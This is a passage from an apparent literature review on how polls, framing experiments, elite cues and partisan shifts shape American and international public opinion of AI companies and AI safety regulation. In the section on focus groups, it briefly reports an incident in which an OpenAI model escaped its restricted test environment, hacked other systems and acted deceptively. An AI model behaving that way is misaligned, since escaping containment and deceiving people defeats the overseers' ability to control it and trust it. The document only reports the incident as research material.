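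More recent polls give different impressions depending on the question. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November poll of 2,257 likely voters by the campaign group Demand Progress, found that 70% distrusted AI companies to prioritise safety adequately and 12% trusted them. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey, only 13% agreed that American AI companies respond quickly when their products cause harm, but just 31% agreed that they put profit above the public good, so many people apparently agreed with neither statement. Distrust may have grown since 2023, but these polls can't establish that because their questions and samples differ.

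Bullock and colleagues measured trust in the AI industry by combining the question about safety and profits with two others, on trust in AI companies and on whether developers can control their systems. People who trusted the industry more were less likely to see AI as risky (a correlation of −0.39) and less likely to support slowing its development.

These correlations can't show why people believe that companies put profits first. People may have followed news about the companies' conduct, or heard a politician or scientist call the companies greedy. Or they may have feared AI first and then assumed that anyone building it must be careless. Once the researchers accounted for perceived risk, trust in the industry no longer predicted opposition to bans on advanced AI. The researchers suggest that trust may matter mainly by changing how risky AI seems, but the data would look much the same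 if fear of AI reduced trust in the companies.

General trust could explain much of the pattern. Trust in the industry correlated at 0.68 with a single question about trust in governments' role in AI, and at 0.67 with trust in AI technologies. These correlations fit the view that distrust of AI companies is partly a wider suspicion of powerful institutions. Similar question formats may have strengthened them, but most respondents in mid-2023 are unlikely to have based their answers on detailed knowledge of companies' safety practices. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causation, and call for experiments.

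### Demand for tests that companies don't control

Americans say they want the information they lack. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported requiring independent review before release. Only 9% thought regulations proposed by AI companies were designed mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they were designed mainly to benefit the companies.

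People also care who does the testing. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted each company to (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Respondents could evidently choose more than one. The low support for company testing fits the evidence that institutions gain little by praising themselves.

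Poll respondents can support disclosure without giving anything up. Gallup's survey included a harder choice, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. These answers show that people value safety, but not that they would read the test results or switch to a safer company. American voters similarly support disaster preparedness but don't reward the politicians who fund it.

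Independent testing could make safety records matter more, because people would have less reason to dismiss good results as advertising. But most people would still learn the results from elites, so a company's reputation could improve because of the testers' standing as well as the company's record.

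## Experiments that vary the message or the messenger

To separate the effects of frames from those of cues, an experimenter has to vary the words and the speaker independently. Most experiments on AI have varied only the words, so there is good evidence about frames and very little about cues.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analysed how American media had covered AI and what cues elites had given the public, then ran an experiment within a representative American survey. They randomly varied the content and source of messages on three themes then in the news: racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models. They measured support for regulating AI. The abstract gives no results, so the best evidence from this kind of design comes from an experiment on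 a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. A control group read nothing. Each of the other groups read a short text, from either a scientist or a news outlet, that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using too much. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5, and the table gives each text's effect relative to that average.

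| | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Text praising AI | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Text criticising AI | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Replacing praise with criticism changed the average rating by about 50 points, while replacing the scientist with a journalist changed it by at most about two. The researchers measured many outcomes, and the messenger detectably affected only one, people's preference for a fridge with AI in it. With so many outcomes, this result could easily be due to chance.

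However, this is weak evidence against elite cues. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions carried scientific authority, and neither messenger was a well-known person with allies and enemies. In Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment on international organisations, where the speakers had different stakes, the speaker's identity made more difference.

The frame also had much less effect on policy views than on beliefs. Criticism raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on another 200-point scale, and praise lowered it by 4.2, though that fall could be chance. The gap between the two frames was about 10 points, a fifth of the gap for beliefs. Criticism also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and their intention to use AI by 9.3, while praise had no detectable effect on either. But the favourable text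 was mostly about energy-saving buildings and the critical one was about AI in general, so the two weren't exact opposites.

### Politicians, newspapers and jobs

Parties in Europe and the United States had said little about AI by 2024. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what might happen if politicians began to campaign on it. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 people were a control group, and the rest each read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician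 called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

| Change from the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Is willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear change |

Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The effects were similar in all three countries, so this is one of the few findings about AI messages that clearly aren't limited to Americans.

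The petitions were real and hosted on Change.org, and each matched one of the statements. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't link signatures to the statement a person had read, so the table shows only how the statements affected people's intentions.

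Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a party campaigning against AI companies would say. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention but left people about as willing to sign as before.

The experiment tests a frame rather than a cue, because the politician was fictitious and nobody could follow him out of loyalty or reject him as an opponent. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. His lack of supporters and opponents may explain this pattern, since in Zaller's model a speaker's party often alerts people to a message they would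 want to resist. If a real party leader had made the same statements, opponents might have resisted them and supporters might have changed their views the most. Another possible explanation is that the optimists had more room to become worried.

All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, regulation and spending on education. This may be a salience effect, in which simply thinking about AI and jobs makes people want the government to act, however the message frames the issue.

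An American experiment from May 2024 used longer texts, invented newspaper-style articles of just over 400 words. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group read nothing more, while the others also read an article on how AI would either improve or harm health care, public safety, education and work. The analysis included about 3,000 people. On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits improved people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the article on risks worsened them by 0.80. The article on risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, whereas the article on benefits didn't lower it.

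The researchers didn't vary who had written the article, so this too is a test of frames. They removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. The groups that read an article therefore contained fewer careless respondents than the control group, which may have exaggerated the effects. Each article also made several points, so the results don't show whether people were responding to lost jobs, medical errors or surveillance.

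Changing a message's wording without changing its substance seems to have little effect. Critics often object that saying AI systems "think" or "decide" misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half read articles with human-like language, and the other half read the same content without it. The wording made no substantial difference to their views on losing control of AI, the replacement of workers, safety testing or AI's effect on society.

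A fifth group in the same experiment read articles about severe dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially in a single sitting, so it is unlikely that the wording result arose because the questions couldn't detect a change in views. This group had only 97 of the 815 people in the analysis, and the warnings they read came from no particular speaker. The result suggests that a company trying to reassure people will achieve less by choosing milder words than by talking about a different topic.

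One experiment compares the effects of information and personal experience, which the third view treats as a main source of opinion. Margalit and Raviv, in the *British Journal of Political Science*, followed more than 1,500 workers through three surveys after randomly giving them either a human or an AI "boss". Having an AI boss affected how people did their jobs, but not what they thought about governments using AI to make important decisions. Information about the technology did change their views, even when it contradicted their earlier leanings or their own experience. The finding suggests that using AI at work changes political opinions less than one might expect, but it doesn't rule out a strong effect from layoffs, since a temporary job under an AI boss is much milder than losing a livelihood.

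### Warnings about extinction

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. A control group saw no headlines. The other groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines, with one group reading about extinction, another about present harms and a third about benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the style consistent across groups. The experiments therefore test how the message is framed, while holding its apparent source roughly constant.

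Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The evidence that these headlines distract people from present harms is much weaker. In the second experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after an adjustment for the large number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. People in that experiment considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones whichever headlines they had read.

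Readers seem able to worry about both. The critics could still be right that newspapers and legislatures spend less time on one danger when they spend more on another, but a survey of the public can't test that.

A small, informal test of arguments for AI risk suggests that citing experts can backfire. In its main round, about 500 Americans each read one of eleven arguments and estimated, before and after reading, the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. After reading, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points across the real arguments.

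The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, and people who read it lowered their estimates on average. The likely reason is that it implied that experts put the chance at around 5%. Suppose that each reader moves part of the way towards the experts' figure:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × 5%

where w is the weight the reader gives to the experts. With a weight of 0.2, someone who began at 24% would fall to 20.2%, while someone who began at 2% would rise only to 2.6%. Since most people began above 5%, the average would fall. On this explanation, people did follow the experts, and a cue that campaigners use to raise alarm reduced it. Many people evidently believed that the danger was greater than the experts thought.

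The choice of statistic matters here too. The 5% figure probably comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median answer to a similar question was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Someone whose own estimate was the median of 11% would have had reason to lower it after hearing 5% and to raise it after hearing 16.2%.

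The test had only about 45 people per argument, too few to rank the arguments reliably. One of the eleven was a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, yet people rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity. Tests that ask people which message is most compelling, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, may therefore provide little evidence about which message changes beliefs.

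Kestin and Soares's own study looked at a much longer encounter. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same set of questions before and after the event.

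Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs most, by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to conclude much from.

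The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no comparison group, and 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early, the true change was smaller than the measured one. Soares was both the speaker and one of the people who reported the results. It's also impossible to tell how much of any change came from the argument and how much from the person making it. Most people will hear far less about extinction from AI in their lives than this audience heard in an hour with a dedicated campaigner.

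### Speakers people know

Apparently, no published experiment has told a randomly chosen group of respondents where a real party leader stands on AI. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the view that people follow elites makes its strongest predictions about party leaders.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes close. Some Americans learned about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones, to test whether partisans would discount bad news about their own side. The outcomes included support for an immediate halt to developing powerful AI. In one sample of 1,477 people, who on average strongly preferred Republicans, about 41% supported the halt. But the experiment linked the parties to their candidates' use of AI, not to a position on how society should treat it.

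Demand Progress (2025) did link a policy to a real leader in its poll. It told Democratic voters that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, then asked what Democratic leaders should do. About 70% wanted them to oppose the bill. No similar group answered the question without Trump's name, so the result doesn't show how much his name mattered.

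Focus groups come closest to testing company heads as messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its restricted test environment, hacked into other systems and acted deceptively. Participants of both ideologies now found catastrophic risk much more plausible, and most had not previously heard of the incident.

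If this result is reliable, a description of what an AI system did can persuade people who don't trust the industry's leaders. That would support the view that people judge companies by their safety performance if they are told about it. But the evidence is weak. Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random or report how many took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and adding an admission that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. The incident was also new information, whereas many participants had probably heard executives' warnings before. A stronger test would give both halves of a random sample the same account and vary only whether it came from a named executive or an independent investigator.

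A messenger's political reputation did affect persuasion in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026). They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the respondent's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, leaving most of the effect intact. People who had read the warning argued back more and were less receptive. This is an effect of a cue about the speaker, though the chatbot's words varied between conversations.

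Researchers could use Barber and Pope's method to test a party leader's influence on opinion of AI. They could truthfully tell one group about Trump's "hoax" remark, tell another about the "constitution" he announced for technology leaders, and tell a third nothing about him. If, compared with the third group, his supporters were less worried in the first and readier to accept safety rules in the second, they would be following him rather than a settled view of AI.

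### Size, duration and competing messages

The effects look smaller on questions less closely related to the text. The experiments used different scales, so for a rough comparison each effect is given as a percentage of its scale's length. Critical texts changed beliefs about their subject by 15% in the environmental experiment, 13% in the experiment with newspaper articles and about 7% in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. In the first two, support for regulation changed by only about 3%. Some of the effect on beliefs may only reflect memory of the text. People who have just read that AI uses as much energy as whole nations may be repeating what they read when they rate its effect on the environment.

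Longer texts seem to work better than short ones. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, a single favourable or unfavourable sentence made little difference. Support for developing AI was 59% after the favourable sentence, 55% after the unfavourable one and 58% after neither. Outside a survey, many people see only a sentence or a headline, if they see anything. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after scientists and company heads issued their joint warning in 2023. By contrast, Battiston and colleagues let people continue only after they had correctly answered questions about the politician's statement, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a reading test.

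The little evidence on how long the effects last suggests that they are short-lived. About two months after the first survey, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again. The groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any particular policy. With that many people in four groups, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about five points. The second survey would probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed one that had shrunk to three. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened between the two surveys and may have made respondents forget a few paragraphs about AI.

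A short-lived effect may still matter. Experimenters usually deliver a message once, but party leaders and newspapers repeat theirs. If each repetition renews the effect, a steady campaign could keep opinion shifted for years. Hou and colleagues similarly suggest that human-like language could have an effect over years of exposure even if one reading changes nothing. None of the AI experiments covered here tests repetition over months.

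Messages about AI also rarely go unanswered in public, and the balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how people respond to good and bad news together. If the effects of the two halves simply added up, the statement would have raised demand for intervention by 6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1 points, and the actual rise was 4.0. Concern about job losses would have risen by 9.2 points but rose by only 5.5, so on jobs the good news apparently offset more of the bad news than simple addition would predict. The pessimistic half still had the larger effect on both measures, so concern and demand for intervention may rise even when a company answers every warning with a promise.

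Direct rebuttal may reassure people more than good news does. In the informal test of arguments for AI risk, some early participants saw counterarguments listed below the argument. Of these 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. In the later main round, without counterarguments, rises slightly outnumbered falls. The researchers didn't assign people to these rounds at random, so the comparison only suggests that a warning can alarm people on its own but reassure them when they read it with a reply.

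## Experiments that vary what the company does

Researchers have seldom varied what they tell survey respondents about how an AI company behaves. In the most detailed attempt, *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore in February 2024 to grade invented companies. Each description had five sentences, one per feature, and each feature had three levels. Each participant graded 40 companies. The researchers treated the first 13 as practice, which left 16,200 grades to analyse.

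The table gives each level's effect on the grade, compared with the worst level of the same feature.

| Feature | Worst level | Middle level | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Doesn't explain how its technology works | Explains selectively: +1.82 × about half (+0.87) | Explains fully: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Neither envisions benefits for society nor uses customers' feedback | Envisions benefits only: +0.69 | Does both: +1.52 |
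| Standards | Follows its own | Follows national ones: +0.47 | Follows international ones: +0.62 |
| Data quality | Trains on a little public data | Trains on a lot of public data: +0.43 | Trains on a little data designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in certain complex ones: +0.12 | Also works in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

Selective explanations raised a company's grade by 0.87, about half as much as full ones did. Every effect in the table except the +0.02 differs reliably from zero. The paper doesn't give the length of the grading scale, so the effects are most useful in comparison with each other. The researchers' model predicts a grade of about 2.9 for a company at the worst level of every attribute and about 7.4 for one at the most valued level of each. Transparency accounts for 40% of that difference, benevolence for 34%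 and reliability for only 3%.

Participants also chose between pairs of companies, each at the middle level on every feature but one. When that feature was good, the company that explained its technology fully won 72% of its comparisons, and the one whose technology handled the most environments won 38%. When it was bad, the company that explained nothing and the one that followed only its own standards were the least popular, winning 37% and 40%. People split almost evenly when those two were paired with each other, so self-regulation may put people off more than the grades suggest.

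Prissé and colleagues think technical performance mattered little because people expect to use AI for ordinary tasks and assume it will do those well enough. They also suggest that an explanation can reassure people who don't understand it, because those people expect others to examine the technology and tell them whether to trust it. If so, disclosure works partly by giving elites information they can use to judge the technology.

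However, "reliability" in this experiment is not safety performance. Even the least capable company made technology that worked in standard environments, and no participant read about a product that had hurt anyone, so the result doesn't show that people would overlook an accident. Transparency and standards are closer to safety performance, but the sentences about transparency were about how the technology works, not the results of safety tests.

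The wording may also have favoured transparency. Full explanations are obviously better than none, but seeing why a small, specially designed dataset might be better than a large public one takes some knowledge of AI. The participants were also unusual. They came from Telegram groups for people who take part in experiments, and two-thirds had a university-level education. Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI far more than Americans trust theirs, so Americans might give less credit for following national standards.

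*Beyond the code*, an online experiment with 537 people, also found that signs of transparency made people more satisfied with the company behind an AI system, apparently by raising trust in both the system and the company.

### Safety against innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much people value safety itself. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their aim (to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation), who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally).

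People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Putting government rather than firms in charge added 2.9 points, as did international rather than national regulation. The 12.5-point average includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When one aimed at safety and the other at innovation, the results imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%. When people rated the proposals separately on a seven-point scale, aiming at safety raised support by only 0.22 points.

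| Effect on the chance of winning, in percentage points | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 |

The estimated effects of safety in India and China could be due to chance, as could those of government control in India and South Africa. The estimate for China is precise enough to rule out a safety effect much above three points, but the effect in India could be as large as six points.

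Americans' slight preference for government over firms may be partly due to the lack of a mixed option. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, offered 2,000 American adults six ways of managing powerful AI, including control by the US government, control by a private company and no oversight. The most popular were partnerships between several countries and partnerships between government and business.

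No politician, scientist or executive recommended any of the proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, so people valued safety without being shown an elite cue. The preference for safety also varied little between left and right, or between people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly and everyone else. If people had learned this preference from rival party leaders, Zaller's model would predict a wide gap between left and right, especially among the well informed. People may still have absorbed earlier warnings that leaders agreed on.

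The wording could explain some of the preference, because "people's safety against AI harms" sounds more personal than "technological innovation in AI". The researchers tried to limit this problem by describing both benefits and risks before each set of choices. Those risks included lost jobs, biased policing and arms races, but not human extinction.

The experiment also tested policies, not companies. People may want rules that put safety first without knowing which companies already behave that way.

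### Audits, labels and incidents

Experiments on audits come closer to testing a company's record. In one experiment with 3,002 people, firms gained public approval by having their AI audited, and people valued outside audits more than internal ones. This agrees with Gallup's finding that Americans prefer that independent experts test AI.

A label can tell customers that a system has passed an audit. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) found that labels affected trust and willingness to use AI more when the stakes were high. Labels could ease worries about privacy, but worries about how well the system worked were harder to address. A later experiment found that labels raised trust whether the stakes were high or low, and that seeing a labelled system made people trust unlabelled ones less. A company that refuses an audit could therefore lose trust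 once its rivals have passed one.

It is less clear what would happen to a company that failed. The closest evidence comes from election audits, in which officials check votes after the count. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran survey experiments with 2,000 Americans and found that how officials conducted an audit affected confidence much more than its results did, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If people judge AI companies similarly, they may care more about who tested a model than about a modest difference in its score. But voters also care which candidate won, and an AI audit has no equivalent.

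No published experiment appears to have randomly told some respondents about an accident at an AI company, or about a safety promise the company kept or broke. Focus groups run by Engagious heard about a real incident involving an OpenAI model, but the reported results cover how plausible participants found catastrophic risk, not what they thought of OpenAI. In the first round, before hearing about the incident, participants supported six proposed measures, including mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

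Research on what people buy could show whether they would give anything up for safety. Lee and Yang (2026) registered an experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, in which about 5,000 Americans would choose between AI assistants that differ in features such as provider, performance, access and price. The registration doesn't list safety record as a feature. Adding it would let researchers estimate how much more people would pay for an assistant from a careful company.

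### From an experiment to public opinion

All these experiments give people information that most would never come across. Outside a survey, the effect of a company's safety record on average trust is roughly

share who hear about it × share of those who believe it × effect on those who believe it

Suppose, hypothetically, that a good safety record raises trust by 15 points among people who know about it and believe it, but only 10% of the public hears about it and half of those believe it. Average trust then rises by only 0.75 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The experiments mainly measure the effect among people who know about the record and believe it.

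A real event could also have a larger effect than an experiment suggests, because a single sentence about an invented company is much less vivid than weeks of news about a real accident, especially one that hurt somebody.

### The missing test

To compare the effects of safety performance and elite cues directly, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment. Everyone would read about the same company. A random half would read that an independent inspector had found its safety record good, and the other half that the inspector had found it bad. Within each half, some people would read that a public figure they trust had praised the company, and the rest that the same figure had criticised it. The inspector would need to be the same throughout, because the inspector's reputation could also influence people.

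No published study appears to have used this two-by-two design. The nearest equivalent, described in Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), is an experiment with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. Participants saw an invented social media post about either a visible or an invisible risk from AI, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The experiment varied the message and its source separately, but the message concerned a type of risk, not a company's record. Each of the twelve groups also had only about 53 people.

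The next table gives invented results for the missing experiment. Each figure is the percentage of people who would trust the company if one of the three views were right.

| View | Good record, praise | Good record, criticism | Bad record, praise | Bad record, criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People follow elites | 60% | 32% | 56% | 28% |
| People judge safety performance | 60% | 54% | 32% | 26% |
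| Jobs, experience and older distrust matter more | 30% | 28% | 27% | 25% |

The effect of the record is the average of the two good-record groups minus the average of the two bad-record groups. It is 4 points if people follow elites, 28 if they judge performance and 3 on the third view. The effect of praise rather than criticism, calculated the same way, is 28, 6 and 2 points respectively. The most informative groups are those in which the record and the cue conflict. If people follow elites, they trust a careless company praised by someone they admire more than a careful one criticised by the same person, whereas if they judge performance, they trust the careful company more.

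Small effects alone wouldn't prove the third view, since they could also mean that people hadn't read the texts or didn't believe them. Researchers would need to check for both, and to ask participants beforehand about jobs, use of AI and trust in technology firms. If the third view is right, those answers should predict people's trust in the company much better than which text they read.

Real results might also support a mix of the two views. Praise might raise trust by 20 points when the record is good but by only 4 when it is bad, which would suggest that people listen to elites but check what they say against the facts. Detecting such a pattern takes a large sample. With 2,000 people in four equal groups, the margin of error is about 4.4 points for the overall effect of the record or the cue, but about 8.8 points for the difference between the effect of praise when the record is good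 and its effect when the record is bad. Halving the 8.8-point margin would take 8,000 people.

Researchers would need to test milder and stronger versions of both the safety record and the elite cue, because a hidden accident would probably outweigh a lukewarm compliment whichever view is right. They should also include groups that read the praise or criticism without any safety record, since that is how most people hear about AI companies. If a cue had a large effect on its own but a small one alongside the inspector's findings, much of elites' influence would depend on the public not knowing companies' safety records.

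## Party leaders and the growing gap between Republicans and Democrats

No experiment has tested how a real party leader's position on AI affects public opinion, but the Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question before and after Donald Trump embraced the AI industry. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards the party, who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

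| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | +14 | 37% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | +14 | 38% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | +13 | 52% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | +9 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 | 50% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | −7 | 52% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Zaller's model predicts such a parallel rise when leaders aren't divided by party, and in those months the most prominent warnings came from scientists and company heads. After 2023 the parties moved in opposite directions, but these shifts almost cancelled out, so the last column shows little change.

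In 2021, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats on this question, and the gap was twice as large as it is now. It closed by 2025, and Democrats have since become the more concerned party. Party leaders had said little about AI in 2021, so the early gap probably had other causes. One may be age, since Republicans are older on average. In 2021, 43% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. In March 2024, a survey by the Polarization Research Lab (2024) still found Republicans slightly more worried than Democrats about AI's effects on privacy, national security and elections.

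Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it has hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Cue theory predicts this pattern if committed partisans follow politics most closely. But these partisans also have the firmest views on business and government, and Pew grouped people by ideology rather than by attention to politics, so other explanations are also possible.

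### Trump, his critics and the Democrats

Trump has mostly treated the AI industry as an ally. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI, a policy known as pre-emption, by putting a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill. 99 senators voted the ban down, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. After a second attempt failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. In it, he told his adviser David Sacks, an investor in AI, and the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. Trump has also resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

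Some prominent Republicans disagree about AI. In September 2025, Melania Trump praised it at the White House as potentially the greatest engine of progress in American history. Senator Josh Hawley gave Trump supporters "a different message", according to an article excerpt on the Institute for Family Studies website. Hawley has said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, accuses AI companies of putting profits before American workers, as does the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, according to *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*.

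Democratic leaders were slow to take a position. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, avoided taking a stance on pre-emption, saying the matter hadn't yet reached the leadership. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports his remark alongside a poll in which 61% of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed pre-emption. A month earlier, The New Republic's *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?* had treated the party's position as an open question.

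This timing fits poorly with the view that people follow elites. Concern among Democrats had already risen by five points between 2024 and June 2025, before their congressional leaders had taken a clear position. Democrats may have been reacting against Trump, since people can take a cue from someone they dislike by moving the other way. They may also have listened to Sanders, journalists or campaign groups. Or they may have changed their minds without any politician's influence, and their leaders followed later.

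### When one party's leaders disagree

Cue theory predicts different results when the parties oppose each other and when one party is also divided internally. In the imaginary country used earlier to explain Zaller's model, attentive supporters of the two parties ended up 58 points apart when all of Party A's leaders called an AI company dangerous and all of Party B's leaders called it safe.

Now suppose that three of B's ten messages come from a senator who thinks the company is dangerous. An attentive supporter of B has no partisan reason to resist him, so she accepts 70% of the messages she receives from him, compared with 10% of those from A's leaders. She gains 3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.89 reasons to call the company dangerous from the senator and 0.9 from A's leaders. With the one she started with, she has 3.79 such reasons out of 9.2 in total, so her chance of answering "dangerous" is 41%,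 up from 21% when her party's leaders were united. An attentive supporter of A answers "dangerous" 82% of the time. The gap between them has shrunk to 41 points, and their average has risen from 50% to 62%.

A few dissenters can therefore leave a party's supporters divided, even if most of its leaders agree. Republicans in 2026 look somewhat like this, with 49% saying they are more concerned than excited about AI. But Republicans who distrust AI may have been influenced by Hawley or by their electricity bills, and Pew's question can't show which. Trump also reaches many more people than his critics do.

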